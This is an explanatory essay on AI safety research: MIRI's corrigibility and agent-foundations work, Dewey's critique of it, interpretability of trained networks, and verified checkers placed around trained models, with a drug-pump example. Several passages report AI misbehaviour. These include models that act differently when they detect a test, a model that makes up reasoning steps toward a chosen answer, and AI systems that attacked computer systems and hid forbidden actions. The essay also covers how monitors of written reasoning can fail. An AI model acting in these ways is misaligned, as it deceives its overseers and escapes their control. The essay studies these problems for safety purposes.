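If normal work is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 10, the bonus for shutting down is 90, and the agent expects 100 either way. It then has no reason to care whether anyone presses the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If a repair took any resources, the agent would leave the button broken. Soares and Fallenstein considered the technique only a partial solution. Telling an agent to have little effect on the world is also harder than it sounds, since even the computer's own memory is part of the physical world.

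An agent that people can correct still needs goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write down everything people want, so an AI would have to learn it from examples, which can fit more than one rule. Suppose the training data label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits might be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the AI could satisfy it by building smiling dolls. They therefore asked how a system could notice which distinctions its examples leave open, such as whether the figures are real people, and ask its operators about them. The system would also need to know which distinctions matter, so that it didn't ask about irrelevant ones, such as whether there is a breeze.

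### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of MIRI, published his assessment of highly reliable agent design. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, but found the results unpersuasive and not very faithful to MIRI's views. He relied instead on a simpler argument, which starts from the premises that advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world and that people may at some point no longer be able to intervene. He argued that designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even small ones could be disastrous.

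Dewey found AIXI unsatisfying for the same reasons as MIRI did, and he agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody could explain why it would be safe. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide that explanation, and he gave rough probabilities for his doubts.

He thought the theory had only about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. He could not find any case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that it had inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

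Dewey was also troubled that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own advisers, to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews were mostly unfavourable. Dewey thought few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he rated as a very significant step forward, because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style. But he did not think this fully explained the lack of support among AI researchers, because the reviewers had understood the papers well and the advisers, whom he trusted most, were also unconvinced.

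He was pessimistic about MIRI's approach mainly because he thought it about 75% likely that training AI to reason as people do, using their examples and feedback, was more promising. He relied on an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to know that they don't want it to kill them. Such a system doesn't have to get human values exactly right at first, because if it is roughly right, it will ask its users what to do and won't manipulate them, so it can improve from there.

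Dewey concluded that if highly reliable agent design reached maturity and people did little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of helping significantly. Allowing for other research, he put the chance at about 10%. He still wanted it funded, since few others would fund it and a 10% chance of being very useful was worth paying for. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

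Soares replied that Dewey's summary of the case was decent. He feared mistakes like a small decision in the early 1970s, about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, that still causes security holes decades later. He did not expect an advanced AI's code to be free of bugs or proved safe. He thought a careful team would most probably fail because it could not build AGI, or because it saw that its system was misaligned but could not fix it in time. In his view, AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used.

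Dewey then asked for examples of failures that the research would prevent. Soares answered that a research problem usually did not correspond to a single kind of failure, because better understanding would help prevent many kinds at once. This is a reasonable description of basic science, but it makes the claim very hard to test because there is no particular result to look for.

Dewey's doubt about applicability has held up well, since developers did not build today's trained networks from any theory on MIRI's agenda. But this does not settle whether learning from people is enough to make such systems safe, which was the more important part of his disagreement with MIRI.

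### New foundations in place of gradient descent

By 2017 MIRI was already trying something more practical. Its leaders thought that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and that most kinds would take years to make safe once built. They wanted developers to be able to say what problem each important part of a system was solving, and to accept only changes that kept this possible. This plan covered all of the system's serious thinking, whereas in 2015 Soares had asked for "at least some" designed components.

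Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains today's networks, does not produce systems of that kind. Soares described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would replace gradient descent and be as widely useful, but transparent from the start. MIRI did not try to match machine learning in speed or efficiency, and Soares warned that its algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics. MIRI hired engineers as well as mathematicians and kept the technical details private.

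Soares said the aim of both the old and the new work was "deconfusion", which he defined as being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At 10 he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians were in 1700, but by 20 he had learned Georg Cantor's clearer concepts. He thought researchers were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a task. He also thought someone could build AGI before they resolved this confusion, just as evolution produced human intelligence blindly. People now use birth control, even though evolution selected them for reproducing.

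This work was the most direct attempt yet to meet Soares's 2015 requirement. In 2018 he wrote that none of the researchers expected it "to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he reported that it had "largely failed", in that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million that year, and some of the researchers left.

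Because the details were private, outsiders have had little evidence for choosing between Soares's three explanations. The failure is evidence that designing an alternative to gradient descent is very hard for a small group, but much weaker evidence that it is impossible. It also has little bearing on the more modest approach of keeping gradient descent and adding verified parts around the trained network. Some of MIRI's researchers, including Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, kept working on the theory.

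### From research to politics

In 2015 Soares named a second specialising assumption besides the one about software, which was that MIRI would do almost only technical research. He stressed that getting the world to use a safe design was also a problem of global coordination, but he left that problem to others. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. Its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

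ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused much of this change. Some at MIRI had expected the models to be less capable and the public and politicians to take the danger less seriously. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away.

According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and it still supports a small amount. For 2026 it planned to spend about $8 million, including $2.3 million on research, most of it into how governments could halt AI development. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book made the public case for a halt, and MIRI published a draft international agreement alongside the book. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI reports receiving $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and says that recent donations have roughly tripled its reserves.

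In its account of its history, MIRI now writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their present methods and understanding. Soares's requirement is therefore still part of MIRI's position, but its leaders have given up hope that they or anyone else will meet it in time.

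Soares now thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). In an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he compared the AI companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but do not make the potion of immortality work. He wants the United States and China to track advanced chips as they would the material for nuclear weapons, and he believes an agreement between the two would be enough. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* adds that he would still allow narrow systems, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

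The change also altered Soares's view of brain emulation. By early 2024 he had proposed that researchers stop pursuing AGI as new software and work on emulating human brains or making people more intelligent. He thought this would be much less risky, and that regulators could more easily tell whether it had succeeded. He and Yudkowsky believed that people should leave alignment to smarter humans in the future. The plan would first need a long halt to AI development.

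## Trained networks: software that nobody designed in detail

While MIRI looked for a replacement for gradient descent, AI companies used gradient descent to train larger and larger networks. The leading systems of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came out of that work. They fit neither side of the contrast Soares drew in 2015. They copy nobody's brain, so they are de novo software, but people designed only the process that produced them.

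### What people write

OpenAI's engineers designed only part of GPT-2 XL, a language model the company released in 2019. They decided that it would have 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in all, and which parts could pass information to which. Training then adjusted about 1.5 billion weights, which determined what each neuron responds to without anyone deciding it.

The instructions for training a network can be very short. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's training program nanoGPT has two files of about 300 lines each and uses a general software library for the arithmetic. It can train the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, or about 200,000 per line of code. A user can define the larger GPT-2 XL instead by changing three numbers.

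The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and nearly all of them are weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Programs that train models of this size are much longer than nanoGPT, because they have to divide the work among thousands of chips and keep running when one fails. But even a program of a million lines would have only one line for every million weights.

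After a network learns to predict the next word, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes researchers who develop methods, practice environments and datasets for this stage, and who "research and attempt to implement" an ideal persona for the company's models.

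Some developers also write long documents about how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These come close to the specification that Achiam wanted AI developers to write. But a computer could check seL4's code against its specification line by line. Developers instead use a behaviour document to write training examples and grade answers, then test how closely the weights reflect it.

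| What people write | What it settles | What training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How many layers and neurons there are and how they connect | What each neuron responds to |
| Loss and scoring rules | Which outputs score well in training | How the network produces those outputs |
| Choice of texts and tasks | What the network meets in training | What it learns from them, and so what it does elsewhere |
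| Behaviour documents | What the developers want | How closely the weights match it |

In 2015 Cannell compared the training process to an army of engineers who each work on a tiny portion of a circuit while the researcher manages the whole. The comparison describes the division of labour well, but gradient descent doesn't produce the explanations that an engineer could give on request.

### What Soares asked Cannell

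In the discussion under his account of MIRI's approach, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future, who knew how to build AGI, how the system modelled the world at many levels, from diamonds down to quantum fields. He strongly expected the programmer to describe a system that builds such models when it runs on lots of data, and then to walk him through how it discovered general relativity. He asked whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to know only that the system was a big neural net that had been trained for a long time.

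Cannell instead predicted that the system would combine many neural networks, some of them brain-like, and that its makers would understand its circuits well enough to show Soares a single change of goal passing through one region.

Today's developers can give the beginning of the answer Soares expected. They can describe how to set up a network so that it learns about the world from data, but they can't provide the walk-through, so the answer that neither man predicted is the closest to the truth. Velocity Eleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei's April 2025 remark that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Another commenter in the 2015 discussion had warned that learning algorithms were becoming more opaque as they gained autonomy. A different participant wrote that nobody sincerely believed superintelligent AI built from deep neural networks was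 around the corner. In 2025 a reader came back to call this "deeply ironic".

Soares was wrong about what developers could build without the missing theory. He knew of no way to set up a system that would "knowably and reliably" model the world at many levels, and suspected that researchers lacked the tools. Without those tools, developers built systems that can discuss diamonds as jewellery, as carbon atoms and as quantum states. One commenter had predicted this, arguing that any system with limited computing power must keep several models of the world and switch between them, so ordinary AI research would have to solve the problem. But nobody can yet do what Soares wanted the models for, which was to pick out a system's concept of diamond and write a goal in terms of it that would survive further learning.

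### The case for working with trained systems

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for studying such systems in November 2016, when it was still unclear whether they would lead to AGI. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for AI that matches people without revealing any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10%, and thought a careful forecaster in 1990 could have given roughly the same estimate.

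Researchers could start on it immediately, he argued, because the training methods already existed and most alignment ideas did not depend on the details still to come. Suppose that they do depend on a detail, and that the likeliest version of it has probability $p$. Researchers who simply assume that version will be right a share $p$ of the time. Learning the detail first would therefore make their work more productive by a factor of at most

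$$\frac{1}{p}$$

which is only 2 if $p$ is 50%.

MIRI's researchers thought that aligning AI of this kind was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that this claim is very hard to establish because it covers every method anyone might ever think of. He added that if it were true, people would urgently need to know, because they would have to agree not to build such systems. MIRI has since acted on that second point by campaigning for a halt, although it has not proved that alignment is infeasible.

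Christiano pointed out that reinforcement learning needs a score that a computer can calculate, such as profit, and that nobody knew how to make it pursue what people want. A powerful enough system that maximised profit might manipulate governments as readily as it made better products. His forecast has proved far more accurate than the odds he gave it suggested, but the problem of scoring what people want is still unsolved.

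Richard Sutton gave a more general reason to expect trained systems in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In seventy years of AI research, he found the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the subject, which helped at first. Then computers became cheaper, and search and learning, which are general methods that could use the extra computing power, overtook the hand-built systems by a wide margin.

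If Sutton is right, trained components will eventually outperform any hand-designed component that does a system's thinking. MIRI's plan in 2017 to replace gradient descent was a bet against this pattern. But Sutton's examples, such as chess programs, are all judged only on performance. People may want an AI component because they can check it, as they can the seL4 kernel, even if a trained one would do the job better.

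A developer whose safer design lags in capability also has to compete with its rivals. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Amodei called this substantial, since leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind them. By those figures, a developer whose safer design delayed it by a year would fall behind most of its rivals, including those in China. MIRI's alternative to gradient descent would probably have lagged by much longer. A law that applied to everyone could remove this disadvantage, and Amodei has called for measures to control the pace of AI development.

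Google DeepMind's safety plan follows from similar considerations. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that some other approaches could provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they focus on safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly, which would let developers test each safeguard as models improve. The plan covers AI that performs about as well as the top 1% of skilled adults and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later. It is therefore reasonable for the next few generations of models, but it does not replace what Soares was trying to do.

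### Grown, not crafted

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against trusting trained systems. They describe AIs as "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the AI itself. They compare an AI's weights to DNA, since a biologist can read every letter of a baby's genome without knowing what the child will think about.

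Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training selects for good behaviour, but many different internal goals could lead to the same behaviour during training. They expect the goals that training happens to produce to have strange results once the AI has options it never had before. For example, evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

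The claim about ignorance is hard to dispute, and the heads of AI companies make it themselves. The claim about goals is less settled. If Christiano is right that a system with roughly the right goals would let people correct it, training only has to get the goals roughly right. Yudkowsky and Soares think that isn't enough, because a superintelligence would push any error to an extreme and would not let anyone fix it. Experiments on today's models can measure how often training produces unintended behaviour, but they can't show whether the people in charge of a superintelligence would get a second try.

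It is also uncertain how much researchers can learn about later models from today's. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* compares today's models to the hand-written computer opponents in shooting games of the 2000s, which nobody would study to learn how a language model works. The comparison would be apt if AGI came from a new kind of algorithm, but it is weaker if AGI comes from larger networks trained in the same way, because gradient descent would then have produced both today's models and AGI.

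People have often used things before they understood them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the example of the steam engine, which worked for a long time before scientists studying it developed thermodynamics. A theory of trained networks might likewise come later. Soares worries that, unlike a steam engine explosion, a superintelligence's failure might leave no survivors to study what went wrong.

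### Reverse-engineering a trained network

In 2015 Soares expected people to reverse-engineer the brain and write software from what they learned. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability are now trying to reverse-engineer trained networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with networks of at most two layers, whereas the language model GPT-3 had 96, and found small mechanisms that help a network continue a pattern from earlier in a text.

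Researchers had hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One explanation was that networks represent concepts with combinations of neurons. In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. This gives a network a very large vocabulary, since even 10,000 neurons can form

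$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million pairs}$$

Researchers call such a combination a feature, and they train a second network to find features automatically. In 2023 this worked well on a network with only 512 neurons. In full-sized language models the features were vaguer. One that supposedly meant "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring passage, and different teams found different sets of features in the same model.

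The most detailed results from this method came in March 2025, when Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features and traced how these influence one another. When they gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

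Soares wanted an AI to be able to look inside its own model of the world and find things such as carbon atoms there. Here researchers, not the AI, looked inside the network, found one small piece of what it had learned about the world and changed it. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words of a line, such as "rabbit", often became active before the line began. In another case the model started from a target answer and made up an intermediate step that would lead to it, so its written reasoning would have misled anyone who trusted it.

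Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight like this for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their copy of the model also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it can't explain why the model attends to them. They called the gaps "unacceptably large" for anyone who wants to guarantee that a powerful model is safe. Finding no dangerous mechanisms with these tools would be only slight evidence that a model has none.

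### Whether single neurons make sense after all

Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire had helped spread the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, he argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this idea was mostly a mistake. A famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the essay, the neuron detects a V shape that both share. Other neurons seem to develop additional, related responses during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

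A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

The blogger thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% compares figures from different models. The earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, so part of the jump comes from the change of model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The larger uncertainty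 is what counts as one meaning, which Cammarata admits depends on the researcher's judgment.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in ways that depend less on judgement. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

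Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that the descriptions are complete. Random text is an easy test because it rarely resembles whatever a neuron responds to. The 2.9% is an average, so it could hide a large effect on a few rare texts, and safety researchers most need to find rare behaviour. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's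 workings.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right because Cammarata counts the neurons that someone can label, while Hilton estimates how much of the network's computation anyone can explain. A list of labels resembles the parts list that Sandberg and Bostrom put at the lowest level on their scale of progress towards a brain emulation. Such a list would be very useful, but it does not explain how the parts work together.

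### Complete data, partial understanding

Interpretability researchers have much better access to trained networks than neuroscientists have to brains. A probe in a human brain picks up only about 100 neurons, whereas a computer can record every neuron in a trained network for every word it processes. Neuroscientists have to infer the strength of a synapse, usually from dead tissue, but anyone with a network's weights can read their exact values. Interpretability researchers can also repeat an experiment under identical conditions, switch any neuron off and on again, and save the network at every stage of its training.

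Researchers can also change a network's design and train it again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Cammarata retrained the old image-recognition network with later improvements to its architecture and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. This broadly held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes.

Despite these advantages, researchers understand only a small part of any large model, so missing data can't be the only thing that makes brains hard to understand. The weights of a trained network are like the unreadable list of neurons and connections that Byrnes imagined, but without measurement errors, and researchers have still learned little from them. This supports the suggestion, made under Benson-Tilsen's post, that a complete brain scan might teach AI developers little about intelligence. It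 also weakens Soares's expectation that people would extract the brain's algorithms before they could copy it. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because serious work on interpretability is less than a decade old and a brain may be organised in ways that are easier to recognise.

### Translating activity into sentences

A newer method skips the parts and asks for a description of what the network is representing at a given moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, $V$, learns to turn an activation $h$ (the long list of numbers inside the model at one point in a text) into a few sentences. The other, $R$, learns to rebuild the numbers from those sentences. Training reduces the error

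$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

so the sentences have to carry the information needed to rebuild $h$. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method picked up cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its answers never mentioned one. The team confirmed the findings with independent methods.

The formula does not reward descriptions for being true. Suppose a model is helping a teacher with a recipe for onion soup. A description that mentions the soup but calls the teacher a nurse might still be enough to rebuild the numbers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of this weakness on 40 conversations. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one to four false claims added only 56 to 64% of the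 time, compared with 50% for guessing.

According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), more training does not reduce the rate of verifiably false claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increase with training even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do. Chen slowed that increase by training the describer on the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of on a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to make fewer false claims and draw on several layers and positions at once. They found that long training can still make it worse at some auditing tasks.

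### Why Anthropic's team gave up on full explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction first. It stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and now picks problems where it can measure whether its tools help. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda attributes the change partly to a result from Anthropic. Researchers there wanted to stop a Claude model from behaving differently when it detected a test, and adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations worked better than more complex methods.

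Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months.

Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. Many developers check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this without waiting for a complete theory of the network.

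The team is getting better results from translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

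## Putting designed and verified parts around trained models

Nobody can explain a leading trained network well enough to vouch for it, but engineers can surround one with parts they do understand. In 2015 Soares asked for "at least some components" built for safety. A small, carefully designed checker beside a huge trained network would satisfy a weak reading of that request, though this is not quite what people at MIRI had in mind. Yudkowsky thought that the parts choosing a system's policies needed rigour most, and a checker leaves those parts unchanged. The case for a checker is that a bad choice does no harm if a more trustworthy part must approve it before it is carried out.

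### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states this idea in general terms. Dalrymple also wrote the plan for emulating humans before 2040. He and his colleagues want a powerful AI system to come with a number, such as an upper limit on its chance of causing a certain harm, as regulators expect of aircraft and nuclear plants. They cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

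A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model, or to find a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Because the AI's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, the AI can be a trained network that nobody understands.

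Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
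| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, so no amount of ordinary testing qualifies.

Dalrymple and colleagues focus on the world model, rather than on making the AI itself readable and proving things about it, because they expect the world model to be simpler in many cases. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. They add that only experience can show which approach is easier in a given field.

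### A drug pump with a checker

Suppose a trained network controls a pump that injects a painkiller under a hospital patient's skin once an hour. The network learned from thousands of patients, and nobody knows how it chooses a dose. A checker sits between the network and the pump.

The state of the patient is two numbers, the milligrams of drug under the skin, $s$, and in the blood, $b$. According to the world model, half the drug under the skin passes into the blood each hour, while the body clears a fraction $k$ of what was in the blood:

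$$b_{\text{next}} = (1-k)\,b + 0.5\,s \qquad s_{\text{next}} = 0.5\,s$$

Doctors do not know this patient's exact $k$, so the model allows any value from 0.1 to 0.3. The specification forbids every state with more than 10 mg in the blood, because too much of the drug can stop a patient's breathing. The fallback is to give no drug.

There are 6 mg in the blood and 4 mg under the skin, and the network proposes a dose of 4 mg. The checker calculates what would happen if the pump gave this dose and then nothing more, assuming the slowest clearance the model allows.

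| Dose | Blood after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mg | 9.4 mg | 10.5 mg | 10.4 mg | Rejected |
| 3 mg | 8.9 mg | 9.8 mg | 9.7 mg | Approved |
| None | 7.4 mg | 7.7 mg | 7.4 mg | Fallback |

The 4 mg dose stays within the limit for the first hour but exceeds it in the second. By then the drug can't be removed, so the checker has to predict the dose's later effects before approving it. The pump gives nothing unless the network proposes a smaller dose that passes.

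The proof that this works is short. Slower clearance always leaves more drug in the blood, so a patient who is safe at $k = 0.1$, the slowest clearance the model allows, is safe at every other allowed value. The checker approves a dose only if the patient would stay safe with no further doses, so giving nothing is still safe an hour later, whatever the network proposes then. The same holds in every hour that follows. The proof covers untested proposals and assumes nothing about the network.

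### How each part can fail

The world model can be wrong about the patient. If the patient's kidneys fail and the body clears only 2% an hour, the approved dose of 3 mg raises the blood level to 11.8 mg after four hours. The model also leaves out the tablet a nurse might give and what happens between whole hours.

The specification can be wrong even when the model is right. A frail patient may be in danger at 8 mg. The rule also doesn't require pain relief, so a pump that never gave any drug would satisfy it.

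The verifier can have a bug, or the pump can deliver a different dose from the one approved. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The fallback is safe only because people can survive without a painkiller. Stopping a diabetic's insulin or switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state.

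They also suggest monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. After a 3 mg dose, the pump's model predicts between 7.7 and 8.9 mg in the blood an hour later, but the patient with failing kidneys would have 9.4 mg. A monitor could detect the mismatch and stop all further doses, but it could not remove the dose already given, so the level would still reach 11.8 mg.

Suppose that the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in each step. A system with a proof then stays within its specification for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

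$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 per hour, the pump's guarantee holds with a probability of about 98% over a week, but only about 42% over a year.

Someone still has to find out what $\varepsilon$ is, and the limits of testing apply to that too. The proof moves the testing problem from the network to the world model. For a drug pump this helps, because doctors can measure clearance rates in thousands of patients, and the same model and checker would work for every later version of the network.

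### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most uses. The proof for the seL4 kernel, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over most of this work, perhaps starting with a system that could only interact with a proof checker and add to a library of proved facts.

AI has since written a far larger proof than seL4's. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had put the whole argument into a form that a computer could check. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set dozens of copies of Claude to work on this. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, they finished in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13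 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. That is more than five times the size of Lean's main library (DAPLab, 2026). DAPLab, a Columbia University group, helped build the platform that let the agents work in parallel. The platform keeps all the statements in one tree linked by proofs.

*Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) reports that by November a newer Anthropic model had redone the Fermat proof in 30 hours. That is almost nine times as fast as the first attempt three months earlier.

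The Fermat proof has about 65 times as many lines as the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough, because the projects used different languages and an AI may need more lines than a person to prove the same thing. Even so, a proof this long would have been far too much work for a human team.

Nobody has to read the 13 million lines or trust the AI that wrote them. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. The checker itself must be correct, however. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made it accept a short, false proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running a proof through a second checker written by different programmers would catch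 most mistakes of this kind, though Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share faults.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make specifications easier to write. In its technical report on the project, Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what that line means, but no such line exists for "this AI will not harm anyone". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to produce the same proof, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result and everything about what formalisation can now do. Likewise, an AI that proved the drug pump's checker correct in a minute would add nothing to what doctors know about the patient's kidneys.

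### The British programme that changed course

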